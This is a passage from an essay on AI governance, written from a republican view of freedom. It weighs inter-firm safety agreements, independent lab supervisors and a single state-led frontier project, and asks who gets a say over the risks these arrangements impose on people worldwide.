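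If the firms managed to agree on limits, they would become a team. They could set the total risk together and raise it again by agreeing to relax the limits. The people they endanger would have no part in either decision. Similarly, three masters who agree to beat their slave only on Sundays restrain one another and leave him better off, but they still give him no say in how he is treated.

The firms might also use their agreement to raise prices or keep out a newcomer, which is why competition regulators are suspicious of deals between rivals. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, worries that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation, such as joint safety testing. It would be perverse to stop firms from agreeing to endanger people less. But a republican has her own reason to be wary of the agreement, and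 it would be better to allow it only if someone outside the firms can enforce it.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose placing an independent supervisor in each laboratory who could halt certain training runs and releases. The supervisors would be paid from a common fund, not by the firms they supervise, and wouldn't report to the firms' chief executives. Their power to halt work would take effect only once enough laboratories had signed the contract, so that no firm had to stop alone. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that a firm facing an expensive halt could withdraw from the contract or move its work abroad, and they think the arrangement will eventually need a law behind it. They compare it to the New York clearing house, an association of banks that examined its members and expelled those that failed, until statutes replaced this system. Under the clearing house, bankers supervised one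 another, and their customers had no vote.

### A single project led by a state

Merging the firms would end the race. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) considers a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies that would carry out the largest training runs and gradually absorb the remaining projects. Belfield thinks it could be safer and more legitimate than projects run by technology companies or by one state. In the example, one project with a 1 per cent risk would replace three firms with a total risk of 2.97 per cent. With nobody to race against, it might be able to reduce the risk further.

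That would be a large gain in safety, but replacing three masters with one doesn't in itself make people freer. Whether they are freer depends on whether anyone can overrule the project. A legislature might find it easier to inspect one organisation and dismiss its director than to keep track of several firms. But rivals currently restrain one another a little. An engineer who thinks A is reckless can join B, and B has good reason to publicise A's accidents. A single project would remove these checks, and it would probably work under tight security, which would make its decisions harder for outsiders to challenge. If it also built the most powerful AI in the world, it might have far more power over people than A ever had. Like Plant B, it could easily be less dangerous than its predecessors but have more discretion.

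An alliance of elected governments could perhaps give its own citizens an outside official or court with the power to stop the project. It is much less clear what the alliance would provide for anyone else.

Belfield combines the project with an international agency and an agreement on computer chips. Countries without a certified system for regulating frontier AI couldn't import the most advanced chips. This would help stop rivals from filling gaps, since a firm like D would struggle to get started. But the woman in Kenya would then depend on the agreement's leading members for access to chips as well as for her safety. If Kenya had a vote on the rules, she would gain a share of control she doesn't have now. But if Kenya could only accept or refuse rules that others had written, it would be much like a worker choosing whether to sign a contract.

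The people who run AI firms seem to have something like the second arrangement in mind. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that three of them want a body with international reach, with the United States setting its terms. The roughly 96 per cent of the world's people who live elsewhere would be relying on a government they can't vote out, though they might well be safer than they are today.

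Giving countries without frontier firms seats on the agency, and enough votes to halt a training run, would help solve this, but the countries with the firms would have to agree to it. Those countries may find it easier to agree with each other. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty letting each other's inspectors onto their missile sites, which shows that even bitter rivals can submit to checks. The treaty probably made people in India safer, but India had no inspectors at those sites and no say when the treaty collapsed in 2019.
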